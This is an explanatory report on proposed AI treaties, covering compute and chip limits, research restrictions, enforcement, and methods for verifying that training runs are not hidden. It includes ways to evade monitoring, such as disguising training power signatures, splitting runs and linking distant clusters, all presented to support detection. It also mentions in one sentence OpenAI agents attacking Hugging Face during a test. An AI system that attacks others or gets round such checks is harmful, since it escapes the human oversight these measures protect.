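A person with 16 chips could thus secretly do a run that needs approval, but would probably give up on a forbidden one. Someone who hid 1,000 chips could finish a forbidden run in 12 days. So could someone who linked about 60 legal clusters over the internet, if the slow connections caused no delay. The draft closes this second route on paper by treating chips that work together on one job as a single cluster, wherever they are. It also restricts research into training methods that would make such links practical.

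The bottom row concerns facilities that the treaty allows. The owner of 100,000 monitored chips could exceed the training limit in an afternoon, so occasional visits would be useless. Under the draft, inspectors would monitor these facilities continuously, and owners would have to switch off any chips whose use nobody could check.

A country could also expel the inspectors and start training openly. How long others would have to respond depends on how much compute a dangerous AI takes, which nobody knows. With 100,000 chips, the country would reach 10^25 FLOP in 28 hours and 10^27 in about four months. If the world instead dismantled its AI chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to build the capacity for training. Scher and colleagues would keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI, and they are optimistic that close monitoring and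 a willingness to enforce the treaty would be enough. Their optimism is much more plausible if a dangerous AI takes far more than 10^25 FLOP.

### When better methods overtake the limits

Algorithmic progress would make any fixed limit less safe each year. Under the draft, the head of the technical body could tighten the limits at once if waiting would be dangerous. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both agreed to keep it.

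The technical body would test models from the approved runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP to learn when a limit was out of date. These tests would detect gradual progress among developers who follow the rules, but not a new method kept secret. The difficulty of finding small clusters also limits how far the permitted cluster size can fall. Scher and colleagues expect that clusters of 10,000 chips would be fairly easy to find, that clusters of 1,000 might be harder, and that clusters below 100 could be quite difficult.

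The draft therefore restricts four kinds of research:

- methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train;
- methods for training outside monitored facilities or evading the training limits;
- better ways of manufacturing AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

Chip research is on the list because more efficient chips use less electricity for the same work, which makes a data centre easier to hide. Research for a particular purpose, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, would stay legal if it didn't advance general abilities. But a better way to train a medical model may also work on a general one, so a division of the technical body would have to decide such cases.

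The closest precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produces it, even someone with no connection to the government. No court has settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

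The difficulty of obtaining uranium and plutonium also reinforced nuclear secrecy. If a new approach to AI needed only a few researchers and ordinary computers, no comparable obstacle would slow them down. Scher and colleagues think a determined intelligence service would probably notice a large secret research programme, but concede that a small one like this would be harder to find. The restrictions would probably still slow research a good deal, since most researchers want legal jobs and need funding, colleagues and somewhere to publish.

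### Models that already exist

Developers have published the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of many models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and no government can get all the copies back. The draft lets people keep using these models but limits further training to 10^23 FLOP. This limit has to be lower because further training starts from a capable model.

The chip limit gives much weaker protection here. On the faster assumptions above, 16 H100s would reach 10^23 FLOP in about ten weeks, compared with two years for a forbidden run from scratch. The draft also applies the cap to each run, so somebody could try to split the training into runs just below 10^22 FLOP, which need no approval. Negotiators could fix this by adding up all the later training a model receives, but they would need a way to link runs of the same model.

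People can also improve a model without training it, for example by finding better prompts or letting it work longer on each problem. The draft has the technical body watch for such gains but does not limit the FLOP used to run a model. Scher and colleagues say that limiting that would require more invasive monitoring, because inspectors would have to find out what a model is doing, not just whether someone is training it. They considered it less urgent because, in August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem able to contribute much to building a superintelligence. That judgement is now more than a year old. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were running in a test, and a limit on training would not have prevented the attack.

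Aguirre proposes that governments forbid any AI that has used more than 10^27 FLOP in total or that runs at more than 10^20 FLOP a second, which is about the full speed of 100,000 H100 chips. The second limit would restrict how fast an AI system can work, including a system made of many connected models, even if nobody trains it again.

His total includes all the computation that contributed to the model. If a company trains a model with 8 × 10^26 FLOP and then spends 3 × 10^26 on fine-tuning, the result is over the limit, although neither stage is on its own. The total for a distilled model includes the total for the larger model it was distilled from. This closes the gap that the draft treaty leaves for split runs, but only if inspectors know the model's whole history. A developer who had secretly distilled a competitor's model could claim to have trained it from scratch, and inspectors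 might not be able to disprove this from the weights alone.

Aguirre's training cap is a thousand times higher than the draft's. He intends it to prevent a runaway superintelligence, and accepts that, unless it were quite low, it probably wouldn't stop less extreme AI from causing serious disruption or acute risks. For such systems he relies on safety regulation and on strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm even if it wasn't careless. The strictest liability would apply to AIs that combine great autonomy, generality and intelligence. If dangerous AI needs only 10^25 FLOP, his cap is far too high, and preventing harm would depend mostly on courts and regulators. If it needs 10^28, the draft treaty forbids many harmless models. Aguirre also expects that better methods may force governments to lower his limits, or may make limits on compute largely irrelevant.

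He thinks the United States could begin alone by asking companies that operate there or use American-made chips to pause any run above the cap. It could end the pause if other countries refused to follow. Chip makers would later build controls into their chips so that large clusters need regular permission to keep working. Enforcement would then involve only a few companies.

### Who would decide

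An Executive Council would govern the draft treaty, with the United States and China as its first members. Every decision would need the consent of both, and either could veto the technical body's decisions. Scher and colleagues defend this by arguing that these two countries lead in AI and no agreement would work without them. Other powerful states could join the council later.

If Anyone Builds It proposes a council of fifteen instead, with seats for the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members. Most decisions would need only a majority. The difference matters most when a leading power is under suspicion. A majority of the fifteen could order a short-notice inspection of an American or Chinese site over that country's objection, while in the two-member council the suspect could block it. But neither government seems likely to accept a treaty that lets smaller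 countries outvote it on its own security. The two-member design partly makes up for the suspect's veto by having each country keep investigating the other through its own intelligence services.

### Sanctions, sabotage and deterrence

If there is credible evidence that a government or company is trying to build a superintelligence, members of the draft treaty would normally begin with trade restrictions, frozen assets and visa bans, or take the matter to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they could take what the draft calls Protective Actions, which include cyberattacks on the project, seizure of its chips and military strikes on its data centres. The attacker would have to explain publicly what it was targeting and what would make it stop, and could not use the operation to take territory or change a government. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

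The draft presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is trying to build a superintelligence. Members therefore don't have to argue about the developer's intentions, but the presumption covers a company that trains an oversized weather model as well as a secret weapons project. Any attack would still have to be necessary and proportionate. The council would review it afterwards, but because the council decides by consensus, the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

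*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, relies on a similar threat without first requiring a treaty. They call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks and then, if necessary, with strikes on data centres. Each state would know this and hold back. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that the great powers are already in roughly this position, because large AI projects are easy to find and damage.

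Deterrence of this kind doesn't require rivals to trust each other or let in foreign inspectors. But each state has to notice the other's project in time, recognise that it has gone too far, and be able to stop it. "A bid for dominance" is open to interpretation, and a government that waits for certainty may wait too long. According to MIRI, a state that believes it can finish before anyone stops it may take the risk, and rivals that have their own chips and doubt that sabotage will work may also decide to race.

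A treaty with low limits gives states an earlier and clearer reason to act, since a training run of 10^24 FLOP either took place or didn't. It also gives a suspected state a way to prove its innocence before anyone attacks. But the treaty depends on the threat of force against a state that ignores sanctions. It adds rules and warnings to deterrence, and would probably fail if its members were unwilling to carry out the threat.

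### Countries that stay out

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did nothing about other countries, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years. The treaty would therefore need to restrain countries that never sign it.

The nuclear precedent is only partly encouraging. Almost every country has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but India, Pakistan and Israel never did and built nuclear weapons. North Korea joined, withdrew and then tested a bomb. The treaty survived these failures because a few more nuclear states did not end the world. A similar record would not be good enough for an AI ban if a single superintelligence could. MIRI accepts that a pause can't remove the risk completely unless it covers the whole world, and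 that a partial pause lets the least cautious developers continue.

The proposal deals with countries outside the agreement mainly by denying them AI chips. A coalition that included China, the United States and their close allies would control nearly every step of AI chip production. Outsiders couldn't buy new AI chips or the equipment to make them, and their existing chips would gradually wear out or become obsolete. They could rent computing time inside the coalition, but only on monitored machines.

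Taiwan would have to take part even though many governments, including China's, don't recognise it as a state. It already accepts international nuclear inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, through an arrangement with the United States and the inspecting agency. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

Smuggling could defeat these controls. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China despite American export restrictions. If a country outside the agreement obtained only 10,000, it could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about four months. The coalition would have to find a cluster of that size and be prepared to disable it.

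Researchers could also move abroad. Few people can advance the best AI, so even a small number could make a large difference to a country that had none. The draft would forbid members and their citizens from funding, teaching or otherwise assisting banned research anywhere in the world, and MIRI wants researchers who do this work abroad to risk arrest. MIRI also suggests paying former AI developers to do safer research, which would make them more expensive for an outside country to hire.

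Companies in countries that stay out would have lower costs because they wouldn't pay for monitoring, and their competitors inside the coalition might then press their own governments to leave. MIRI proposes that members ban imports of AI services from outside and offer new members supervised access to the coalition's computers. The founding members could pay for most of the early monitoring, which a small country would struggle to afford. These benefits would appeal to a government that wants useful AI at a reasonable price, but they would do little to persuade one that expects superintelligence to give it power over everyone else. With that government, the coalition would have to rely on withholding chips and threatening force.

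A country that left the agreement could be more dangerous than one that never joined, because the members would own most of the world's AI chips. The draft requires a year's notice, during which the departing country must hand over or disable its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. A government determined to build a superintelligence might refuse. Scher and colleagues mention stronger safeguards that they left out of the draft, such as having the United States and China install kill switches in each other's clusters, using chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences, and moving the most important data centres to third countries that could seize them.

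## How compliance with computing limits could be checked

Members of a treaty that limits chip clusters and training runs would each want to know whether the others comply. Nobody has run an inspection regime for AI, but researchers have designed most of the parts and begun to test some of them. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the work into four tasks:

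- confirm that the declared jobs really produced the models and outputs the owner reports;
- confirm that those models, data and code have the properties the rules require;
- confirm that the declared jobs account for everything a known data centre did;
- confirm that nobody has an undeclared data centre or a large, scattered collection of chips.

One proposal describes six layers of verification, each a largely independent source of evidence. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, taps on the network, and sensors that measure physical quantities such as power. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

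Before drafting the treaty, Aaron Scher co-wrote *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), which surveys methods for locating AI chips, checking that known chips are not being used for a large training run, and checking that tests of a model are authentic. Locating chips comes first because inspectors can only check the use of chips they have found.

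### Finding the chips

Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres. Such sites may be hard to find, and improvements in distributed training let several distant sites train a model together, so a search for a single huge building could miss them. New chips can be recorded at the few factories that make them.

Chips sold before the treaty are harder to trace. Scher and colleagues propose requiring owners to report them and having police and intelligence agencies check the reports against sales records, electricity use, public information and tips. If the agencies found a discrepancy, inspectors could visit the suspected site at short notice (a challenge inspection).

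Suppose sales records show that a country bought a million chips, but chip owners there declare only 970,000. Some of the missing 30,000 will have broken. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites a supercomputing centre that replaced about 0.45% of its 1,056 AI chips each year. At that rate, about 4,500 of the million chips would break each year, which leaves most of the gap unexplained. Inspectors would also need to see the broken chips, because 4,500 working chips falsely reported as broken would be enough for several dangerous clusters.

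Avellar and Grunewald, who write about enforcing American export controls, rate document checks as low in effectiveness because companies can forge documents. They rate visits as highly effective but expensive. Inspectors can still be deceived during a visit. In a 2026 indictment, US prosecutors accused three men connected with the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to prosecutors, dummy servers with copied labels and serial numbers stood in for machines already shipped, and one defendant posed as a law firm's assistant during the inspection. Inspectors should therefore confirm that the equipment works and that the people showing them around are who they claim to be.

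Between visits, cameras could show whether chips leave the building. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already monitors nuclear material with cameras in tamper-evident housings. Inspectors could also choose serial numbers at random and ask the owner to deliver those chips to a nearby embassy within 24 to 48 hours. An owner whose chips had gone abroad would struggle to get them back in time. Nobody uses this method for export controls yet, and it would need a central register of who owns each chip.

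### Checking a chip's location from a distance

A chip can also help show where it is. A trusted server sends it an unpredictable message, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key stored inside it. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within two milliseconds of the message being sent must have come from within 300 kilometres of the server. Several servers can narrow the location further.

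Engineers have already built a rudimentary version for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own for its newer Blackwell chips. Avellar and Grunewald put the cost at under $1 million for the chip software and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year for the servers. In March 2026 a US House committee unanimously approved the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require location checks on exported AI chips.

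The method works only when a chip is switched on and connected, so it can't track chips in transit or in a warehouse. It also locates the key, not the chip. Someone with physical access and advanced equipment might extract the key, and the reply would then no longer show where the chip is.

Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, tried to replace the key with a fingerprint of the hardware. Their program makes different parts of a chip race to increase a shared counter. The order in which the parts reach it depends on tiny manufacturing differences, and each new challenge produces a different pattern. They tested 24 rented H200 chips with two challenges, running each ten times. They registered eight of the runs and tried to match the other two to that record. A single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time (95% confidence interval 97.3% to 99.5%).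 Taking the better match of two runs identified every chip (95% confidence interval 98.5% to 100%).

A treaty would have to distinguish millions of chips rather than 24, and Tee and Happel don't yet know whether the fingerprints stay the same as chips age, move or heat up. Timing is also a difficulty, because each run takes about 2.9 seconds and an uncertainty of only 10 milliseconds in that time corresponds to as much as 1,500 kilometres of distance.

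### Looking for undeclared sites

None of these checks would reveal a chip that nobody had registered. *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, an earlier survey, sorts ten methods by the access they need. The first group, which includes satellite images and estimates of electricity use, needs little or no cooperation from the suspected country. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a less robust supplement to their six layers. A large new substation next to a windowless building is suspicious, but the building could contain ordinary servers.

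The IAEA's early focus on inspecting particular declared nuclear facilities helped Iraq's secret weapons programme escape notice in the late 1980s. Afterwards, the agency began to consider everything it knew about a country when deciding where to inspect.

### Telling training from inference

Suppose inspectors have counted 100,000 H100 chips at a declared site. The draft treaty would let the owner run existing models on them but not train a large new one, so the inspectors next have to determine which the owner is doing.

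During a large training run, a site's power consumption rises and falls about once a second. In each step, the chips first calculate and then exchange their results, and they use more power while calculating. Inference has no steady rhythm because it responds to requests that arrive irregularly.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey from April 2026, reported that nobody had published a false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use. Several studies have since published one. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, designed a method that needs only one meter for the whole facility, taking at least two readings a second. The rhythm of a real training run's power use drifts as chips overheat or slow down, so their program tracks it over time instead of looking for one fixed frequency.

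They tested the program on simulated data. When the operator didn't try to hide the training, the program detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of readings, with false alarms in 1% of the periods without a large run. At that rate, an honest site would still have about three false alarms a day. With a whole day of readings, they could limit false alarms to 0.1% of days. They also tried eight ways of disguising training. The most successful hid it from up to 73% of the five-minute checks, but the program still caught at least 87% of such runs within a day.

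In small experiments, that disguise also increased the compute needed to reach the same result by 93% to 267%. A secret training run that would otherwise take 12 days would take between 23 and 44, giving inspectors more time to notice it. But the method works by detecting a rhythm, so other jobs with a similar cycle can also set it off. Nobody has yet tested it on measurements from a real data centre.

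### Measuring individual chips

Other studies have used real measurements, but from a single chip. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a sensor around the power cable of an H200 and recorded 930 five-second samples from 17 language models and 25 other kinds of program. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on. It did worse against some disguises it had not been trained to recognise. For one, detection fell to between 48% and 88%, but a second test that looked for each update to the model raised it to at least 98%.

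Inspectors can't collect examples of every possible disguise. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, therefore built a monitor that learns only what the declared work looks like and raises an alarm at anything else. In a test on one H200 GPU, he hid 188 episodes of training among inference work. The episodes lasted from five seconds to four minutes, and the monitor caught all of them, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

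The false-alarm figure is limited evidence because the chip was idle for nearly all of those hours. It spent less than half an hour answering requests, which is too short to rule out about six false alarms an hour during that work. Even one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean more than 11,000 an hour at a site with 100,000 chips. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms, since a large training run uses thousands of chips together, but only if false alarms don't also occur on many chips at once.

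A monitor of this kind depends heavily on its recordings of permitted work. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recordings, the monitor raised an alarm almost constantly while the chip was idle, which made the mistake easy to notice. In another faulty setup, it missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarm during declared work, so inspectors would have had no sign that anything was wrong. They would need to supervise the recordings and regularly test the monitor with training they start themselves. An alarm means only that the work is undeclared, and the owner may have made a mistake or run a harmless program without reporting it.

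Scher and Thiergart describe a way to prevent large training runs without having to recognise them. Engineers could divide the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry text answers but not the much larger updates that chips exchange in training. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to the owner's code. Training methods that need less communication would weaken this protection.

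### Checking particular jobs by running them again

Power use reveals the kind of work but not its content. A site could train a small permitted model and report a different one, or claim that a job took twice as many chips as it did. Inspectors can check a particular claim by repeating the job and comparing the results, but they first need a record that the owner can't change afterwards.

A *hash* is a short code calculated from a file. If anyone changes the file even slightly, the code changes completely, and nobody can work out the file from the code. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose to use hashes as follows:

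1. Devices on every cable into and out of the data centre hash all the traffic, and the inspectors keep the hashes.
2. The owner stores the traffic itself and the records needed to repeat each job.
3. The inspectors later choose some hashes, and the owner has to supply data that match them.
4. A secure cluster repeats the chosen jobs and reports only whether they comply.

The owner can't know in advance which jobs the inspectors will choose, and data changed later would no longer match its hash. The inspectors see hashes instead of customers' messages, and the owner can verify that nothing else leaves the device. Neither side has to trust a processor supplied by the other, because simple optical parts split each signal so that both can examine it.

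The forum post *If you can't trust then verify* compares the idea with nuclear arms control. For two decades, American inspectors worked outside a Russian missile factory and X-rayed every container large enough to hold a banned missile, while Russian inspectors did the same in Utah. Because they checked what came out, the inspectors didn't need to see everything inside.

Devices that monitor what leaves a building wouldn't stop a hidden training run inside it, but they would make it hard to get the finished model out. Cankaya and colleagues have designed such a device but haven't built it. They think a small team could build a demonstration version in a few months.

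### When an honest repeat gives a different answer

Comparing results is hard because, as *Hawkeye* (2026) explains, even a correct computation may not match its repeat exactly. Chips round off numbers as they calculate, so the order of the additions can change the last digits. In a language model, a tiny difference can change one word, which may change every word after it. In one experiment, a model given the same input 1,000 times produced 80 different answers, even though it was set to always choose the most likely next word.

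In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) found a way to allow for this. A model normally picks each *token* (a word or part of a word) partly at random, using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. If the owner and the inspector use the same seed, they should nearly always get the same token. The inspector runs the original answer through the model and checks which token it would have picked at each position. In honest runs, more than 98% of the tokens matched. Where they differed, the inspector measured how much higher the model scored the inspector's token than the owner's, since rounding errors should change the choice only when the scores are close.

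To test the method, Karvonen and colleagues tried to detect an owner who secretly ran a compressed version of the model, with each of its numbers stored in only four bits. Given a 300-token sample of output from each version, the method would rank the compressed one as more suspicious over 99.9% of the time. Smaller changes were harder to detect, especially when the owner and inspector used different chips. Checking an answer takes less computing than producing it, because the model can process all the tokens at once instead of generating them one by one.

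Instead of repeating the job, inspectors could rely on mathematical proofs that a computation was correct, which don't reveal the data. Producing these proofs is still extremely slow. One system took about 44 minutes to produce a proof for a single token from a small Meta model.

Training is harder to repeat than inference because its results depend on thousands of chips working together, so repeating part of a run could occupy the whole data centre. The forum post speculates that newer methods, in which groups of chips work separately and exchange results only occasionally, might let inspectors repeat one group's work. But these methods also make it easier to spread a run over several sites.

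### How many checks are enough

Inspectors can't repeat everything, but a random sample goes a long way. Suppose a hidden run uses a fraction *f* of a site's chip-hours (one chip-hour is one chip working for one hour), and each check picks a chip-hour at random and correctly establishes what the chip was doing. A single check misses the run with probability 1 − *f*. The chance that *n* independent checks include at least one hit is

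P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If the hidden run uses 1% of the chip-hours, 300 checks catch it with a probability of 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. The table covers smaller runs.

| Share of chip-hours hidden | 100 checks | 300 checks | 3,000 checks | 30,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 95% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 26% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 3% | 26% | 95% |

Three hundred checks work as well for 100,000 chips as for 1,000, provided that the run takes the same share of each, because the formula doesn't include the size of the site. But a given run takes a smaller share of a larger site, so catching it there takes more checks. On the assumptions used earlier, a run of 10^24 FLOP would occupy all 100,000 chips for 2.8 hours, or about 12% of one day's chip-hours, and about 26 checks a day would catch it with 95% probability. If the owner spread the run over a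 month, it would take only 0.4% of the chip-hours, but the inspectors would make about 780 checks in that time, so the probability would still be 95%. Runs need approval from 10^22 FLOP upwards, and catching one that small would take about 2,600 checks a day. That is feasible only if computers do the checking, and the scheme in the forum post includes thousands of automatic checks a day.

The calculation assumes perfect checks. If each check recognised hidden work only half the time, 300 checks would have a 78% chance of catching the 1% run. If one honest job in a thousand failed its check, 2,600 checks would produce two or three false alarms a day. A check of past records may also find a violation only after the model exists. Inspectors who want to stop a 2.8-hour run need a method that works during the run, such as a power meter.

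Random requests to return chips follow the same formula. If 1% of a country's registered chips have disappeared, 300 requests will include at least one missing chip about 95% of the time.

All of these checks draw on what the owner has declared. If the hidden run takes place at an undeclared site, none of its chip-hours are in the pool, so inspectors have no chance of catching it with these checks, however many they make.

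Even at a declared site, the checks cover only the jobs in the owner's records. Inspectors therefore need *compute accounting*, which compares the declared work with everything the chips could have done. Suppose the 100,000 chips were available for 72 million chip-hours in a month, and the confirmed jobs used 71 million. On the same assumptions, the remaining million would be enough for more than three runs of 10^24 FLOP. If power readings showed that the chips were idle for most of that time, much less computation would be unaccounted for.

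### Building the checks into the hardware

Chips could record their own computations. Many already have related security features, such as *secure boot*, which lets a chip start only with approved software. Baker and colleagues think checks built into chips could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, because nothing is closer to the calculation than the chip. However, a rival government might not trust the factory that made the chip. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey's conclusion that no single technique could rule out hidden changes to a chip by a very capable opponent.

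A separate device could do the recording instead. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting each AI chip in a sealed case with a second processor that can read everything going in and out. If somebody tried to open the case, it would erase the secret keys and could destroy the chip. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) also considers cases that only show whether someone has tampered with them. These may be enough where inspectors visit regularly and don't have to stop misuse immediately. Manufacturers have protected small security chips this way for decades, but an AI chip is larger and gives off far more heat. Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips.

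Secure hardware would also help with their third goal, checking that tests of a model are authentic. The draft treaty has inspectors test models from approved training runs, but an owner might submit a weaker model than the one in use. A *trusted execution environment* is a protected part of a chip that runs only approved code and can show which code and model it is running. Inspectors could use it to confirm that the model they test is the one in use. They would still need good tests, and Scher and Thiergart say the science of testing models is in its early stages.

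Some of this equipment is now in pilot projects. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the hardware company Amodo describes a system it is building on a rack of H200 chips, with network taps and the DiFR method for repeating inference. The startup Lucid Computing operates racks of H100 servers on which a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks. That team controls the test plan and publishes both its failures and its successes. These tests should be more informative than the experiments so far, in which researchers mostly attacked their own methods. In Kimpson's study, for example, none of the disguises changed in response to the monitor.

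### Asking the people who would know

A large training project needs engineers, technicians and managers, and any of them could report it. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective, partly because they can help check compliance with almost any rule, including rules about chip production. Baker and colleagues think both are relatively simple and ready to use, but are unsure how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are.

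Suppose each person who knows about a violation has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one report that year is about 87% if 200 people know and 18% if 20 do. A government could lower both figures by choosing its most loyal staff and threatening their families. A whistleblower therefore needs a safe way to contact inspectors and somewhere to go afterwards. *Verification of Frontier AI* (United Nations, 2025) lists such protections alongside technical methods.

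Interviews don't depend on anyone coming forward. Inspectors could question several engineers separately about the same week's work and compare their answers with each other and with the site's records. Inventing a consistent story is harder when it also has to match the power readings. Better lie detectors might help, but Baker and colleagues warn that governments could abuse them.

A country's intelligence agencies can intercept communications, break into computers and recruit informants without other countries' permission or help. But the findings are difficult to share. If the United States accused China on the basis of an intercepted message, other members would have to trust the accusation or see evidence that might expose the source.

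### How the layers support one another

| Layer | What it observes | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip's own activity | Rivals may not trust the supplier | Some features exist; secure designs that all sides accept do not |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The strongest versions need new hardware | Designs and early pilots |
| Physical sensors | Power and similar signals | Different jobs can look alike | Tests on single chips and simulated sites |
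| Whistleblowers | Whatever staff report | A few loyal accomplices may stay silent | Usable soon |
| Interviews | Contradictions in what staff say | Some people lie well | Usable soon |
| Intelligence agencies | Messages, computers and informants | Others can't easily check the findings | Already in use for other treaties |

Baker and colleagues think that each layer, if fully developed, could be enough to verify compliance by itself. With several layers, verification could still work if one failed. For instance, if someone tampered with a network tap, a power meter could still show that the chips had done more work than the owner declared.

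But layers can share a weakness, just as several enforcers could. Network taps and physical sensors both rely on a secure cluster to analyse the evidence, so a flaw in that cluster could affect both. Whistleblowing and interviews both fail if everyone who knows about a violation is loyal to the country hiding it. Baker and colleagues warn that inspected countries could probably get around the technical layers until engineers make substantial progress, so an early treaty would depend heavily on people. Scher and Thiergart similarly judge that most technical methods are years from use, but argue that physical access could often replace them. Under the draft treaty, inspectors would begin with continuous access to the chips and need fewer visits as the hardware improved.

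Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, divide verification methods into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based types, which they regard as complementary. A visit by inspectors would presumably belong to the first type, a mathematical proof about a computation to the second, and a chip that reports its location to the third. The paper recommends that the United States and China look for ways to develop methods both can trust. Trust may matter as much as technical quality, since a country can't rely on a device it suspects its rival of having altered.

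### What could still go unnoticed

The largest gap is undeclared chips. Factory records should cover new chips, but those that changed hands before tracking began may have no reliable history. Finding these older chips depends on intelligence, tips and electricity use, and nobody has measured how often such a search would succeed.

Training spread over many small sites is the other serious gap. Scher and Thiergart think that groups of around 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large training run, so inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres. The six layers are meant for computing on thousands of chips over several months, while the draft treaty forbids unmonitored clusters of more than 16 chips. Power use and satellite images would be of little help in finding hidden clusters between those sizes, so inspectors would have to rely mainly on chip records and on people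 willing to disclose them.

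## Why states resist inspection, and what changes when AI does the inspecting

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. Seismometers couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site, and they could use the visit to spy. The two governments also disagreed about other things, including how the inspections would work, and never agreed on a complete ban. The treaty they signed later that year still allowed underground tests, which were the ones that would have required inspections.

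Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an article for *War on the Rocks*, points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept, not seismologists' findings. If a year brought fifty suspicious tremors, one of them a secret test, and inspectors chose among them at random, three visits would catch the test 6% of the time and seven would catch it 14% of the time. No instrument could determine whether 14% was enough. Governments negotiating a treaty on AI would face the same question, because sensors, sampling and interviews would all leave some doubt about compliance.

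### What inspectors learn besides compliance

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that the main obstacle to limiting weapons is what inspectors would see besides evidence of cheating. Fear of cheating can't fully explain why states so rarely limit their weapons, because a state that wants to prove its honesty can let inspectors in. But monitoring has to reveal enough to expose cheating without giving the other side a military advantage, and sometimes no level of access does both.

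In their model, one state might arm in secret while another monitors it. An attempt to arm costs *k* and succeeds within one round with probability λ. If it hasn't succeeded, the monitor notices it with probability τ. Leaving out a small discount for later rewards, the first state has reason to keep the deal if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

*S* is the largest reward the deal can offer a state for keeping it. *G* is how much better off the state is if it arms successfully than if it is caught. The bracketed term is the probability that the attempt becomes known, either because the monitor notices it or because it succeeds.

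For example, let *S* be 20, *G* 140, *k* 3 and λ 10%. The right side is 11, so the monitor has to detect at least half of all unsuccessful attempts. If satellites and spies detect only 30%, the deal needs inspectors. But the inspectors may learn something so useful that their government would gain more by exploiting it than by keeping the deal. The inspected state can foresee this and refuse to let them in. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that the main results still hold when both states can arm.

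A larger prize makes cheating harder to deter. If *G* is 240, the right side rises to 21, which is more than *S*, so cheating is worthwhile even if the monitor notices every unsuccessful attempt. A government that expects a secret superintelligence to give it power over everyone else is roughly in this position. If the project is slower, with a 5% chance of success in one round instead of 10%, a monitor that notices 42% of attempts is again enough to deter cheating.

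Iraq in the 1990s shows how badly a monitor can misread a refusal. To confirm that Iraq had no banned weapons, inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security office that had hidden the weapons programmes. The same office protected Saddam, and the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. The CIA had already penetrated inspection teams. Iraq obstructed visits to these sites, and senior American officials took this as evidence of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that if inspections had not threatened Saddam's security, Iraq would have accepted them in full and there would have been no war in 2003. That is a strong claim, since it assumes that Washington wanted only reassurance. But captured recordings of Saddam's meetings support the narrower claim that he feared what the inspectors would learn. A government that keeps inspectors out of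 a data centre might likewise be hiding a forbidden training run or protecting its codebreakers.

### Where AI computing falls

Some technologies are much easier to inspect than others. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, compared 24 military technologies on two variables. *Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones. *Integration* is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors need closer access when military and civilian uses look alike, and that access exposes more secrets unrelated to the agreement when the technology is widely used.

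| Military use | How widely used | Example | What states managed to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Narrowly | Long-range missiles since about 1970 | Limits, with few obstacles from the technology |
| Hard to distinguish | Narrowly | Nuclear fuel production | Intrusive inspections |
| Easy to distinguish | Widely | Warships | Limits checked by spying or by restricted visits |
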